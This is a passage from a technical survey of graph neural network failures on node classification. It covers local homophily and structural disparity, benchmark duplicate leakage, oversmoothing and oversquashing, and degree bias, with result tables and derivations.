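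In *Demystifying Structural Disparity in Graph Neural Networks*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2023) prove the second step for a random-graph model. They also show that two nodes with identical averaged features can have different label probabilities, and that the gap depends on the difference in their local homophily. Rarity is part of their account too, since they say the classifier favours the majority that dominates the training labels. The two explanations therefore overlap, but they suggest different repairs. If the model was merely trained on too few of these nodes, a new classifier on the same representations might be enough, but if the representations have lost the information, the layers that produce them need to change.

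Mao and colleagues measured the problem by training only on nodes that follow the majority pattern and testing on the rest. On PubMed, the GCN's accuracy was 51.0%, compared with 89.2% with a random split of the same size. An MLP baseline reached 68.4%. On ogbn-arxiv, the GCN fell from 73.0% to 34.9%, close to the MLP's 33.2%. Because the training set contained no minority nodes, the experiment can't separate the effect of rarity from that of averaging.

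The evidence that homophilic nodes are hard in heterophilic graphs is weaker. Mao and colleagues relied mainly on chameleon and squirrel, where their GCN scored 75.1% and 58.1% with a random split. GCNs get only about 40% on both graphs once the duplicate pages are removed, so these results probably come from the leaky versions. Loveland and colleagues also used squirrel, and Wisconsin, a graph of 251 web pages with fewer than three test nodes in some of the homophilic groups. Their third heterophilic graph, arxiv-year, is much larger. It has the same papers and citations as ogbn-arxiv, but its labels are time periods instead of subjects.

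### A preregistered test

Ness, Ikhwantri and Marijan (2026) set out to separate the two explanations in *Disentangling Homophily and Rarity*. They registered their questions and methods in July 2026, before running the experiments. They used two homophilic graphs (PubMed and ogbn-arxiv) and three heterophilic ones (Roman-empire, Amazon-ratings and arxiv-year).

They compared an MLP baseline with six graph neural networks. GCN and GraphSAGE were the standard models. The other four had designs intended for heterophily:

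- H2GCN-2 keeps a node's own representation apart from those of its neighbours and of nodes two links away.
- GPR-GNN learns how much weight to give to information from each distance.
- ACM-GCN learns a mixture for each node of its own features, an average over its neighbours and its difference from them.
- LINKX does no averaging, and processes a node's list of links separately from its features.

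Each combination of model and dataset had 30 training runs with different splits or random seeds.

Ness and colleagues sorted the nodes into four bands by local homophily and compared the most unusual band, which they call the tail, with the whole test set. The tail is the least homophilic band in a homophilic graph and the most homophilic band in a heterophilic graph. Their main measure was macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each class, then averages across classes, so small classes count as much as large ones. The tail gap is macro-F1 on the whole test set minus macro-F1 on the tail.

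A tail could look hard just because it contains more nodes from difficult classes. To adjust for this, Ness and colleagues reweighted the tail so that its classes had the same proportions as in the whole test set. The table gives the adjusted gaps, and a positive number means the model did worse on the tail.

| Model | PubMed | ogbn-arxiv | Roman-empire | Amazon-ratings | arxiv-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
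| MLP baseline | 0.197 | 0.106 | −0.022 | −0.185 | 0.015 |
| GCN | 0.364 | 0.350 | −0.096 | −0.509 | 0.061 |
| GraphSAGE | 0.350 | 0.366 | 0.106 | −0.324 | 0.001 |
| H2GCN-2 | 0.298 | 0.299 | 0.030 | −0.285 | 0.025 |
| GPR-GNN | 0.348 | 0.303 | 0.030 | −0.484 | 0.013 |
| ACM-GCN | 0.327 | 0.222 | −0.020 | −0.291 | 0.009 |
| LINKX | 0.335 | 0.179 | −0.038 | −0.289 | 0.058 |

On the homophilic graphs, every model did much worse on heterophilic nodes, and the adjustment hardly changed the gaps. Within a single subject of ogbn-arxiv, the GCN was on average about 50 percentage points less accurate on tail papers than on other papers. The heterophilic graphs did not show the same pattern. Every model did better on the homophilic tail of Amazon-ratings, the gaps on arxiv-year were small, and the gaps on Roman-empire went in both directions.

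Ness and colleagues conclude that heterophilic nodes tend to be harder whether or not they are rare. The asymmetry does count against rarity as the main cause, but these graphs are a weaker test than they appear. Ness and colleagues call a graph heterophilic if its mean local homophily is below 0.5. With two classes, neighbours stop favouring a node's own class at roughly that value. With five equally common classes, and the other neighbours spread evenly among them, they stop at 0.2. Amazon-ratings and arxiv-year have five classes each and mean values of 0.38 and 0.29, so their neighbours probably still favour a node's own class slightly. Training on them would do little to teach a model the reversed rule that makes homophilic nodes fail. Roman-empire, with 18 classes and a mean of 0.05, is closer to the case in the theory, and its results were mixed.

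The tails weren't always the rarest bands either. The tail of ogbn-arxiv contains 17.9% of the papers, while the next band contains 12.1%.

An MLP ignores the links, yet its gap on PubMed was more than half as large as the GCN's, so something makes these papers difficult even without averaging. Some may span two subjects and cite papers from both. Others may have the wrong reference label, since a mislabelled paper will usually have neighbours whose labels differ from its own. Averaging then adds to the difficulty, and on both homophilic graphs the MLP had the best score of all seven models on the tail.

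### Changing the neighbours directly

Ness and colleagues also ran an exploratory experiment on PubMed, ogbn-arxiv and arxiv-year, using GCN and GraphSAGE models they had already trained. They rewired links so that each selected tail node gained or lost one neighbour of its own class, which moved its local homophily towards the graph's mean. Every node kept its degree. As a control, they rewired the same number of links without changing the selected nodes' local homophily.

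Compared with the control, tail scores rose on PubMed and ogbn-arxiv, where the change made nodes more homophilic, and fell on arxiv-year, where it made them less homophilic. The change moved nodes towards the typical pattern on all three graphs, so the drop on arxiv-year suggests that unusual neighbourhoods are not the whole problem. The models' weights stayed fixed throughout, so the experiment is better evidence of how a trained model uses neighbours than of what it would learn from a different mixture of nodes.

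### Retraining parts of the model

In the second half of the study, Ness and colleagues tested whether the information needed to classify tail nodes remains in the model. They divided each trained network into an encoder, which uses the graph, and a two-layer head, which doesn't. They then retrained either the last layer, the whole head or the entire model. The first two options keep the encoder's output fixed. All three used GroupDRO, a training method that gives more weight to whichever group the model currently fits worst. The groups were the bands of local homophily.

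The results for three models on PubMed show how much the answer varies. The numbers are macro-F1 on the tail.

| Model | Original | Last layer retrained | Head retrained | Whole model retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphSAGE | 0.532 | 0.648 | 0.688 | 0.694 |
| GCN | 0.512 | 0.537 | 0.620 | 0.634 |
| ACM-GCN | 0.557 | 0.562 | 0.575 | 0.658 |

A new last layer gave GraphSAGE 71% of the gain from retraining the whole model. Getting most of the gain required a new head for the GCN and a new encoder for ACM-GCN.

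The share of the full-retraining gain that partial retraining recovers is meaningful only when the full gain is large enough and the effect of partial retraining is statistically significant. Across all models and datasets, 17 cases met both conditions. Retraining the last layer recovered more than 70% of the full gain in eight of them, and retraining the head did so in 13. Twelve of the 17 cases came from the two homophilic graphs and none from Amazon-ratings. The original classifiers therefore often failed to use information that the encoder had kept, which is evidence against the strongest version of the representation explanation.

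These percentages are shares of the gain from full retraining, and that gain was limited. The GCN's macro-F1 was 0.876 on the whole PubMed test set and 0.512 on the tail, a difference of 0.364. Retraining the whole model raised the tail score by 0.122, a third of that difference.

The gains also usually came with lower scores for other nodes, as the collision in the two-class example would produce. Suppose that +1 nodes with $h = 0$ and −1 nodes with $h = 0.75$ both average −0.6. If training gives enough weight to the first group, the classifier will switch its answer for −0.6 from −1 to +1. The tail score will jump and the score for other nodes will fall, although the two groups still have the same representation. Ness and colleagues chose when to stop retraining by the tail score on the validation nodes, which would tend to encourage such trades. Some of the recovery may therefore be a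 change in which nodes the model gets wrong.

A failed attempt at retraining is harder to interpret, because the information may be missing or the method may have failed to recover it. On PubMed, a different way of refitting the last layer gave the GCN a tail score of 0.551, a little better than GroupDRO's 0.537. Another balancing method did worse than GroupDRO on each of the same three models.

The study also covers only five graphs, all in the transductive setting, and its confidence intervals reflect only variation between splits and random seeds. Ness and colleagues departed from their registered plan by correcting how they calculated macro-F1 and by dropping the requirement for a minimum number of nodes per class in one comparison. After the second change, the adjusted results for Roman-empire became less conclusive.

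### Local homophily depends on the labels

The most serious practical limit, which homophily-balanced splits share, is that calculating local homophily requires true labels. Ness and colleagues formed their bands from the labels of the whole graph, so even a training node's band could depend on the hidden labels of neighbouring test nodes. Their retraining methods are useful for diagnosis, but a company couldn't apply them unchanged to a graph with mostly unlabelled nodes.

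Substituting predicted labels for true ones when computing local homophily fails on the nodes that matter most. For example, the +1 node with four neighbours has a local homophily of 0.25. If the model wrongly predicts −1 for it but gets all four neighbours right, the estimate is 0.75, so the misclassification makes the node look safely homophilic.

Comparing the GCN's predictions with those of an MLP baseline avoids this circularity. When the two models disagree about a node, its neighbours may have overridden its own features. The comparison can't show which model is right, but it needs no labels from the test nodes and would help a tester choose which nodes to examine first.

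### Do specialised models help?

Models designed for heterophily narrowed the gap between groups of nodes in some experiments. On the synthetic graphs of Loveland and colleagues, these models scored up to 0.5 higher in F1 than standard models on nodes far from the graph's typical homophily. Ness and colleagues found smaller gaps for H2GCN-2, GPR-GNN and ACM-GCN than for the standard models on the two homophilic graphs. The gaps shrank most on ogbn-arxiv, where ACM-GCN's unadjusted gap was 0.107 smaller than the GCN's. The heterophily models had no consistent advantage on the three heterophilic graphs.

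That is close to the reverse of what the theory would suggest. For a model that keeps a node's own features separate, Loveland and colleagues replace $b$ in the formula above with

$$b' = \frac{d^2(2h-1)}{1 + d^2(2h-1)^2}.$$

With four neighbours and a typical local homophily of 0.25, separating the features reduces the size of the coefficient from 4 to 1.6, so an unusual node disturbs the prediction much less. At a typical local homophily of 0.75, the size rises from 1.33 to 1.6. In this simple model, separation therefore helps in heterophilic graphs and slightly hurts in clearly homophilic ones. The advantage that Ness and colleagues measured probably has another source, such as the extra flexibility of the specialised models.

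It has been hard to tell whether these designs raise overall accuracy, partly because the benchmarks were bad. For years, most papers on heterophily tested their models on the same six graphs. In two of them, squirrel and chameleon, the duplicates that Platonov and colleagues found made up more than half of the nodes. When they removed the duplicates from chameleon, the accuracy of one specialised model, GloGNN, fell from 70.0% to 25.9%, and its rank fell from third to last among 17 models. Three of the other graphs (Cornell, Texas and Wisconsin) have at most 251 nodes, and one class in Texas has only one node.

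The leak affected both sides' arguments. In 2021, Ma, Shah and colleagues had argued for the GCN partly by citing its wins over specialised models on squirrel and chameleon. The leak made that comparison unreliable, though their theorem doesn't depend on it.

Platonov and colleagues found that standard models almost always beat specialised ones on their new graphs. Keeping a node's own representation separate from its neighbours', an idea from the specialised models, consistently improved the standard models they tried it on. *Position* (2025), a paper on the state of graph benchmarks, objects that the comparison was unequal. The standard models all ran under one protocol with added architectural features, while each specialised model ran in its original code.

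The added features seem to matter a lot. Platonov and colleagues' version of the GCN, which scored 73.7% on Roman-empire, adds each layer's input to its output, so a node's own information can pass through without averaging. In *Re-evaluating the Advancements of Heterophilic Graph Learning*, Luan, Lu and colleagues (2024) tuned an ordinary two-layer GCN on the same dataset and got 48.9%, well below the 66.0% of their MLP. A "standard" GCN that beats specialised models may therefore already contain a simple form of what those models were designed to add. Ness and colleagues used the same layer design, which could be one reason their specialised models showed no clear advantage on Roman-empire.

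Luan and colleagues tested 27 datasets and sorted the heterophilic ones by whether the links helped. They compared two graph models with the same models stripped of message passing. They called heterophily malignant if both graph models did worse than their stripped versions, benign if both did better, and ambiguous if the results differed. Arxiv-year was benign and Roman-empire was malignant. BlogCatalog was also malignant, even though about 40% of its links join nodes of the same class. The GCN scored 79.7% on it and the MLP scored 93.0%. When Luan and colleagues tuned 11 specialised models on these datasets, most weren't significantly better than the best baseline in any of the three categories. Some did better on difficult graphs but worse on easy ones.

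More recent results are mixed. *Heterophily-informed Message Passing* (2025) combines message passing suited to similar neighbours with message passing suited to dissimilar ones. The combination matched or beat the base model in 38 of 40 tests, which covered four base models on ten heterophilic graphs. Specialised models also did better in *HeTGB* (2025), a benchmark of heterophilic graphs whose nodes have text. In one set of results, the specialised model FAGCN beat the GCN by 13 to 22 points on four graphs and tied with it on the fifth. But *Adaptive Heterogeneous Graph Neural Networks* (2025), which covers graphs with several types of node, found that models designed for heterophily often did worse than standard ones when a graph mixed homophilic and heterophilic nodes.

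A specialised model is worth trying on a heterophilic graph, but being labelled as one doesn't reliably indicate that it will help. The fairest test would compare it with an MLP, an ordinary GCN and a GCN that preserves each node's own information, with all four tuned equally and evaluated on several splits. If enough test nodes have labels, the tester can report accuracy separately for each band of local homophily, because a model can improve on one band while getting worse on another.

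## Too many layers and information from distant nodes

Heterophilic neighbours can cause errors from a network's first layer, but other failures depend on the number of layers. Four of these are easy to confuse.

- Oversmoothing means that the representations of different nodes grow more alike with each layer, until a classifier can't tell the classes apart.
- Oversquashing means that a node's vector, which has a fixed size, has to hold information from so many distant nodes that each one hardly affects it.
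- Underreaching means that a node receives nothing from nodes that are more links away than the network has layers.
- Ordinary training difficulty affects deep networks with or without a graph. A common form is vanishing gradients: the signals that training uses to adjust the weights shrink on their way back through the layers, so the early layers learn very little.

Underreaching can cause a GNN to fail even when the graph is homophilic. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Errica (2025), in *Oversmoothing, Oversquashing, Heterophily, Long-Range, and more*, give the example of a graph in which a node's class depends on whether it is more than five links from one particular node. Most links join nodes of the same class, but a two-layer GCN can't solve the task, because a node four links away gets no information about that particular node.

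### Repeated averaging on a small graph

Li, Han and Wu named oversmoothing in 2018, after finding that nodes became indistinguishable as they added layers. Repeating the averaging in the five-paper graph shows how this happens. The weights are again 1, there is no non-linear function, and a positive number means "machine learning".

| Paper | Start | 1 round | 2 rounds | 4 rounds | 8 rounds | Limit |
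|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (machine learning) | 2 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| B (machine learning) | 1 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| C (machine learning) | −1 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| D (operating systems) | −1 | 0.24 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| E (operating systems) | 0 | −0.41 | −0.10 | 0.002 | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| Papers with the right sign | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
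| Dirichlet energy | 6.82 | 0.29 | 0.064 | 0.022 | 0.0034 | 0 |

Dirichlet energy is the usual measure of how much linked nodes differ:

$$E(H) = \sum_{\text{links } (i,j)} \left\| \frac{h_i}{\sqrt{d_i+1}} - \frac{h_j}{\sqrt{d_j+1}} \right\|^2.$$

The square roots are there because repeated GCN averaging makes each node's value proportional to $\sqrt{d_i+1}$.

Two rounds give the best result. They remove 99% of the energy and put all five papers on the right side of zero, including D, which was on the wrong side after one round. Some smoothing is therefore useful, but by the fourth round the influence of the three machine-learning papers has moved the other two to the wrong side.

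A trained classifier could do better than classifying by sign, since any cut-off between 0.20 and 0.31 still separates the two subjects after eight rounds. But the gap between D and the nearest machine-learning paper shrinks by about a fifth with each further round. In the limit, B, C and D have the same value because they have the same degree, so no cut-off can separate them.

### What Oono and Suzuki proved

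Real networks also have learned weights and a non-linear function. Oono and Suzuki (2019), in *Graph Neural Networks Exponentially Lose Expressive Power for Node Classification*, cover this case for a GCN on an undirected graph. They assume that the non-linear function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and that each layer has the plain GCN form, with no extra terms. Their bound is

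$$d_M\left(H^{(l)}\right) \le (s\lambda)^l \, d_M\left(H^{(0)}\right).$$

Here $M$ is the set of representations that encode only a node's degree and its connected component (the part of the graph it has a path to), and $d_M$ is the distance from that set. The number $s$ is the largest factor by which any layer's weight matrix can stretch a vector. The number $\lambda$ depends only on the graph. It is the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues of the averaging matrix $\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\tilde{A}\tilde{D}^{-1/2}$ other than 1, and it is always below 1.

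If $s\lambda < 1$, all information except a node's degree and connected component fades exponentially with depth. In the five-paper graph, $\lambda$ is about 0.79, so this happens whenever $s$ is below about 1.26. Denser graphs tend to have a smaller $\lambda$, so they lose information under a wider range of weights.

The theorem gives only an upper limit on the distance. Training can produce weights with $s\lambda \ge 1$, and the bound then doesn't guarantee that the distance shrinks. The theorem also describes what happens as depth grows without limit, so it can't show that a two-layer network has lost useful information.

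### Measuring oversmoothing

Dirichlet energy depends on the scale of the representations. In the five-paper example, doubling the weight in every round would raise the energy after eight rounds from 0.0034 to about 225 without changing any prediction. On Cora, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Errica found that a GCN's energy collapsed with depth under ordinary weights and exploded when they doubled the weights. When they divided the energy by the overall size of the representations, it stayed nearly flat in both cases. They conclude that oversmoothing is neither universal nor the default explanation for a loss of accuracy, and that researchers should measure whether the classes remain separable.

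Zhang, Higham and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Measuring Oversmoothing in Graph Neural Networks Correctly?*, agree that energy is unreliable but draw nearly the opposite conclusion. They list Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Errica among those who used such measures as evidence that oversmoothing had not occurred. They propose measuring rank instead, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which the nodes' representations vary. If $a_1 \ge a_2 \ge \dots$ are the singular values of the table of representations (the strengths of those directions), two versions are

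$$\text{numerical rank} = \frac{\sum_k a_k^2}{a_1^2}, \qquad \text{effective rank} = \exp\left(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\right), \quad p_k = \frac{a_k}{\sum_j a_j}.$$

Numerical rank and effective rank are both 2 when the representations have two equally strong directions. If one direction is ten times stronger than the other, numerical rank falls to 1.01 and effective rank to 1.36. Doubling all the representations changes neither measure.

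Zhang and colleagues trained separate GCNs and GATs at eight depths between 2 and 24 layers, on seven datasets, with ten runs for each. They then correlated accuracy with the logarithm of each measure, after subtracting 1 from the ranks. The average correlation was 0.91 for effective rank, 0.84 for numerical rank and −0.72 for Dirichlet energy. Less accurate networks therefore tended to have more Dirichlet energy, whereas oversmoothing would give them less.

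This is good evidence that rank tracks the decline better than energy does, but weaker evidence that falling rank causes the decline. Any two quantities that fall steadily with depth will correlate strongly across eight depths, and a network that failed to train could lose both rank and accuracy. High rank doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Zhang and colleagues point out that random features with random labels would have high rank but no pattern to learn.

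### Remedies for deep networks

Plain GCNs do get much worse with depth. In the same experiments, a 24-layer GCN kept 27% of the two-layer network's accuracy on Cora, 52% on PubMed and 9% on ogbn-arxiv. It kept 86% on Amazon-ratings, where a GCN has less accuracy to lose.

Zhang and colleagues also tried common remedies. The table shows the accuracy of 24-layer GCNs divided by that of two-layer GCNs for each of two non-linear functions. Leaky ReLU shrinks negative numbers instead of removing them, and tanh squeezes every number into the range −1 to 1.

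| Added component | Leaky ReLU | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Bias terms (a learned constant in each layer) | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| DropEdge (removes random links in each layer) | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Layer normalisation (rescales each node's vector) | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| PairNorm (holds the total distance between nodes constant) | 0.86 | 0.31 |
| Batch normalisation (rescales each feature across nodes) | 0.88 | 0.82 |
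| Residual connections (add the original features back at each layer) | 1.00 | 1.01 |

Residual connections removed the loss entirely, and batch normalisation removed most of it. DropEdge, designed as a remedy for oversmoothing, hardly helped. The network with residual connections was about as accurate at 24 layers as at two. In networks with residual connections, both rank measures correlated slightly negatively with accuracy, which limits their use as a diagnostic there.

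In *The Oversmoothing Fallacy*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained much deeper GCNs, with up to 1,024 layers, on eight datasets. They combined batch normalisation with skip connections, which carry information past a layer unchanged. Memory limits restricted depth to 64 layers on ogbn-arxiv and 512 on Amazon-ratings. Accuracy stayed stable as depth increased, though many datasets still did best with few layers. The exceptions were squirrel, chameleon and ogbn-arxiv. Results on the first two are hard to interpret unless the duplicate pages have been removed, so ogbn-arxiv is the more useful case.

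### Averaging or ordinary training difficulty?

Park and colleagues argue that most of what researchers call oversmoothing is a collapse of all representations to zero. They measured how similar the nodes became in 128-layer networks on Cora and chameleon, then removed parts of each layer. With averaging alone, the differences between nodes shrank slowly. With only the weights and ReLU, which amounts to an MLP, they shrank about as fast as in the full network. Park and colleagues blame the default starting weights in popular graph network software, which are too small for ReLU.

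That experiment shows that similarity measures can collapse without a graph, since Dirichlet energy and related measures fall whenever the values in the node representations shrink. Averaging could still do harm in a trained network.

*On Vanishing Gradients, Over-Smoothing, and Over-Squashing in GNNs* (Arroyo, Gravina et al., 2025) gives averaging a larger role. It shows that in a GCN layer without a non-linear function, each factor by which gradients shrink or grow is the product of two numbers, one from the weights and one from the averaging matrix. The number from the averaging matrix is never above 1, so averaging adds to the shrinkage that an MLP would have anyway. In the five-paper graph, the second-strongest direction keeps 16% of its size after eight layers, even if the weights are perfectly scaled. A modified GCN that carried most of each node's previous representation forward kept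 its accuracy on Cora as depth increased.

Each remedy does more than one thing, so its success doesn't settle the argument. Batch normalisation stops numbers from shrinking, but it also subtracts the average across nodes, which removes part of what smoothing has made them share. Residual connections help gradients and also restore each node's own features. A more direct test would be to train an MLP at the same depths with the same starting weights. If it lost as much accuracy as the GCN, averaging could hardly be the main cause.

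### How distant nodes lose influence

Alon and Yahav introduced oversquashing in *On the Bottleneck of Graph Neural Networks and its Practical Implications* (2020). They argued that graph networks struggle with long-range tasks because a node has to compress an exponentially growing neighbourhood into one fixed-length vector. Researchers now usually measure this by sensitivity, the amount that the final representation of node $u$ changes when the original features of node $v$ change slightly:

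$$I(u,v) = \left\| \frac{\partial h_u^{(K)}}{\partial h_v^{(0)}} \right\|,$$

where $K$ is the number of layers.

Take a tree in which the root has two children, each of those has two children, and so on. Each layer replaces a node's value with the plain average of its own and its neighbours' values. After $K$ layers, a node $K$ links from the root has influenced it along exactly one path. The root averages three values and every other node on the path averages four, so the sensitivity is

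$$\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{1}{4}\right)^{K-1}.$$

| Layers, and distance from the root | Nodes at that distance | Influence of one node | Influence of all of them together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1/12 | 1/3 |
| 5 | 32 | 1/768 | 1/24 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1/786,432 | 1/768 |

With nine layers, a node ten links away would have no influence, a problem called underreaching. Adding a tenth layer gives it some influence, but only about one in a million.

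Arroyo and colleagues use an earlier bound on sensitivity that multiplies a term for the model's weights by a term for the graph. Larger weights can therefore make up for a small graph term. In the tree, however, doubling every weight would double every node's influence at each layer, so the distant node's share of the total would not change.

Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Errica want to drop the word "oversquashing" because it covers two different problems. A computational bottleneck arises when a node receives too many messages, counting repeats. A topological bottleneck is a narrow connection between parts of the graph. A square grid has no narrow connections, yet the number of messages each node receives grows quickly with each layer. Even a one-layer network has a computational bottleneck at a hub with thousands of links.

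### Does adding links help?

Rewiring adds or moves links to shorten the paths between distant nodes. One common guide is the spectral gap, the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of the normalised graph Laplacian (closely related to the averaging matrix). *Short-Range Oversquashing* (2025) explains that a value near zero means the graph is almost split into separate pieces.

Widening the gap has drawbacks. It usually lowers $\lambda$ in Oono and Suzuki's bound, so it speeds up smoothing, and it increases the number of messages sent to each node. If every node had four links, a two-layer network would send each node 4 + 16 = 20 messages. With eight links, it would send 8 + 64 = 72.

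The best results for rewiring come from tasks other than ordinary node classification. Alon and Yahav connected every node to every other in the last layer, which cut the error by 42% on QM9, a set of small molecules, but by only 12% and 4.8% on two other sets of molecular graphs, ENZYMES and NCI1. Arroyo and colleagues tested links to more distant nodes on two tasks that predict properties of whole peptides. The links alone reduced the error by 22% on one task but lowered average precision from 60.9 to 57.8 on the other. Average precision rose to 69.0 only when the network also had protection against vanishing gradients.

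*Position: Don't be Afraid of Over-Smoothing And Over-Squashing* (2026) reports that reducing oversquashing did not consistently improve accuracy, and questions whether oversquashing matters in practice.

### Errors in shallow models

Most networks for node classification are shallow. Kipf and Welling got their best results on Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed with two or three layers. A developer who chooses the depth by validation accuracy will normally stop adding layers before smoothing seriously reduces overall accuracy, so oversmoothing is unlikely to explain most of the remaining errors.

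Low Dirichlet energy in a shallow network doesn't show that message passing is doing harm. In *Diagnosing GNN Failure Modes with Layer-Wise Probe Entropy*, Bao, Gonzàlez I Català and Liò (2026) found that Dirichlet energy fell sharply in four-layer GCNs on three datasets: Cora, where message passing helped; Amazon-ratings, where it made little difference; and Roman-empire, where it did harm.

The best depth for a whole graph may be wrong for some of its nodes. If every node had 36 links, about the average in Amazon Computers, each would receive about 1,300 messages over two layers, compared with about 19 at Cora's average degree. That many messages would be a problem only if the label depended on details that averaging destroys. When most neighbours share the node's class, averaging more of them mainly removes noise. None of these studies counted how many individual errors came from smoothing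 or squashing, so the claim that they rarely cause errors is a judgement based on overall accuracy.

Underreaching is a more plausible cause in a two-layer network, at least on ogbn-arxiv, where Park and colleagues got better results with more layers. But adding layers also adds weights, which could explain the gain even if information from distant papers made no difference.

A tester can look for oversmoothing and underreaching by training the same GCN at several depths, with residual connections and normalisation, alongside an MLP at each depth. If only the shallower GCNs classify a node correctly, oversmoothing may be the cause. Underreaching is a possible cause when only the deeper GCNs get the node right. If the deep MLPs fail too, ordinary training difficulty is the first problem to fix. Each depth needs several random starts because predictions also vary between training runs.

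## Nodes with few links, rare classes or little nearby training data

Besides depth and local homophily, researchers have linked errors to a node's degree, how rare its class is, and how far it is from the nearest labelled node.

### How overall accuracy hides a group

Suppose a model classifies 1,000 accounts, 100 of which are new. It gets 850 of the 900 older accounts right and 50 of the new ones, so its accuracy is 90% overall, 94% on the older accounts and 50% on the new ones. The new accounts make up a tenth of the nodes but half of the errors. If accuracy on them dropped to 30%, overall accuracy would fall by only two points. Shchur and colleagues saw larger changes on PubMed just from changing which papers were used for training.

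Real graphs show similar gaps. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning*, compared the 20% of test nodes with the most links against the 20% with the fewest. The table gives GAT's percentage accuracy, averaged over five runs. WikiCS consists of linked Wikipedia articles about computer science, and Elec-Computers is a graph of products.

| Graph | All test nodes | Most links | Fewest links | Gap |
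|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 79.2 | 81.8 | 76.1 | 5.7 |
| CiteSeer | 69.6 | 77.5 | 64.3 | 13.3 |
| PubMed | 78.5 | 80.5 | 76.4 | 4.1 |
| WikiCS | 78.9 | 84.2 | 73.2 | 11.0 |
| Elec-Computers | 75.2 | 85.8 | 64.3 | 21.5 |

On Elec-Computers, GAT misclassified 14% of the best-connected products and 36% of the least-connected ones.

When test nodes are divided into small groups, a group can have low measured accuracy by chance. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 90% everywhere, and a tester divides the test nodes into 50 groups of 20. There is an 89% chance that at least one group will have a measured accuracy of 75% or lower. Accuracy by group is therefore hard to interpret without the number of nodes in each group, and a tester who picks out the worst group should check its accuracy on new nodes.

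### Why few neighbours make a noisy average

The two-class example, in which features average +1 or −1 with noise of standard deviation 1, shows how degree can matter. This time, each neighbour has a 75% chance of sharing the node's class, and the model predicts the class from the sign of the unweighted average over the node and its neighbours.

| Degree | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 9 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
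| % right | 84 | 82 | 83 | 85 | 91 | 96 |

A larger neighbourhood averages out both the noise in the features and the random variation in which neighbours a node has. Nodes with one link are classified slightly less accurately than nodes with none, because a quarter of the time the only neighbour belongs to the other class. That neighbour cancels the node's own signal, and the prediction is then no better than chance.

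The benefit of extra links depends on the neighbours' classes. If each neighbour were equally likely to belong to either class, accuracy would fall as the number of links grew, to about 56% at 20 links.

### Competing explanations for degree bias

Degree bias is the tendency of graph neural networks to be more accurate on high-degree nodes. Researchers have proposed explanations since at least 2019, when DEMO-Net gave nodes of different degrees separate weights, on the theory that ordinary networks couldn't reliably tell such nodes apart. In 2020, Tang and colleagues attributed the bias to high-degree nodes having more influence on training and being closer to labelled nodes. In *Theoretical and Empirical Insights into the Origins of Degree Bias*, Subramonian, Kang and Sun (2024) surveyed 38 papers that cite Tang's paper and found many explanations that nobody had tested rigorously and some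 that contradicted one another.

Their own analysis starts from the gap between a model's score for a node's true class and its score for some other class. If the gap is positive on average, then

$$P(\text{other class scores higher}) \le \frac{1}{1+R}, \qquad R = \frac{(\text{average gap})^2}{\text{variance of the gap}}.$$

Subramonian and colleagues show that $R$ tends to be larger for high-degree nodes in simplified networks without non-linear functions between layers. The reason depends on how the network weights neighbours. With a plain average, the representations of low-degree nodes have the same centre as those of similar high-degree nodes but are more spread out. With GCN-style weights, the size of a representation grows roughly with the square root of the node's degree, so the representations of low-degree nodes vary less but lie closer to the boundary between classes.

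They conclude that nodes with many links tend to have a lower probability of misclassification regardless of how the model is trained. The theorem shows only that the upper limit on that probability tends to be lower, and the limit is loose. In the two-class example, the limit is 55% for a node with one link and 23% for a node with 20, while the actual error rates are 18% and 4%.

The table gives their verdict on eight of the explanations, with the number of surveyed papers that proposed each.

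| Proposed cause | Papers | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Small neighbourhoods contain too little information or too much noise | 21 | Supported |
| High-degree nodes dominate training | 7 | Supported for GCN-style weights |
| High-degree nodes gain influence as layers are added | 5 | Doubtful, since the bias appears with three layers |
| High-degree nodes are more often linked to training nodes | 3 | Supported |
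| High-degree nodes cluster around their class or are easier to separate | 3 | Supported |
| High-degree nodes have more neighbours of their own class | 2 | Supported |
| Networks can't distinguish nodes of different degrees | 1 | Doubtful, since training accuracy often nears 100% |
| High-degree nodes have more variable representations | 1 | Doubtful as a cause |

"Supported" means that an explanation fits the theory and the patterns in eight datasets, but it doesn't indicate how much of the bias each cause produces. The training effect, for example, may be temporary. With GCN-style weights, each training step can change the loss less on low-degree nodes than on high-degree ones, so the model learns low-degree nodes more slowly. It can still fit nearly all of its training nodes if trained long enough.

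Subramonian and colleagues found no consistent advantage for high-degree nodes on chameleon and squirrel, and attribute this to heterophily, but those datasets contain duplicate pages, so the evidence is weak. On Amazon-ratings, which is a better test, Guo and colleagues trained GraphSAGE on high-degree products and tested it on low-degree ones. Accuracy was 2.9 points higher on the low-degree products, but the standard deviation across runs was about 3 points, so the result is better interpreted as no penalty for low degree than as a real advantage.

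### How many errors involve low-degree nodes

*Mitigating Degree Bias Adaptively with Hard-to-Learn Nodes in Graph Contrastive Learning* (Hu, Bo and colleagues, 2025) reports F1 scores on PubMed for each degree from 1 to 7. It compares an ordinary GAT with SHARP, a training method that pulls together the representations of papers in the same class and pushes apart those in different classes, with extra weight on the hardest cases. GAT's F1 scores correspond exactly to whole numbers of correctly classified papers, so they can be read as accuracies and converted into errors.

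| Degree | Test papers | GAT errors | GAT, % | SHARP, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 483 | 79 | 83.6 | 87.1 |
| 2 | 153 | 18 | 88.2 | 91.9 |
| 3 | 79 | 5 | 93.7 | 95.2 |
| 4 | 40 | 3 | 92.5 | 97.5 |
| 5 | 35 | 4 | 88.6 | 89.7 |
| 6 | 28 | 4 | 85.7 | 89.3 |
| 7 | 14 | 1 | 92.9 | 92.9 |

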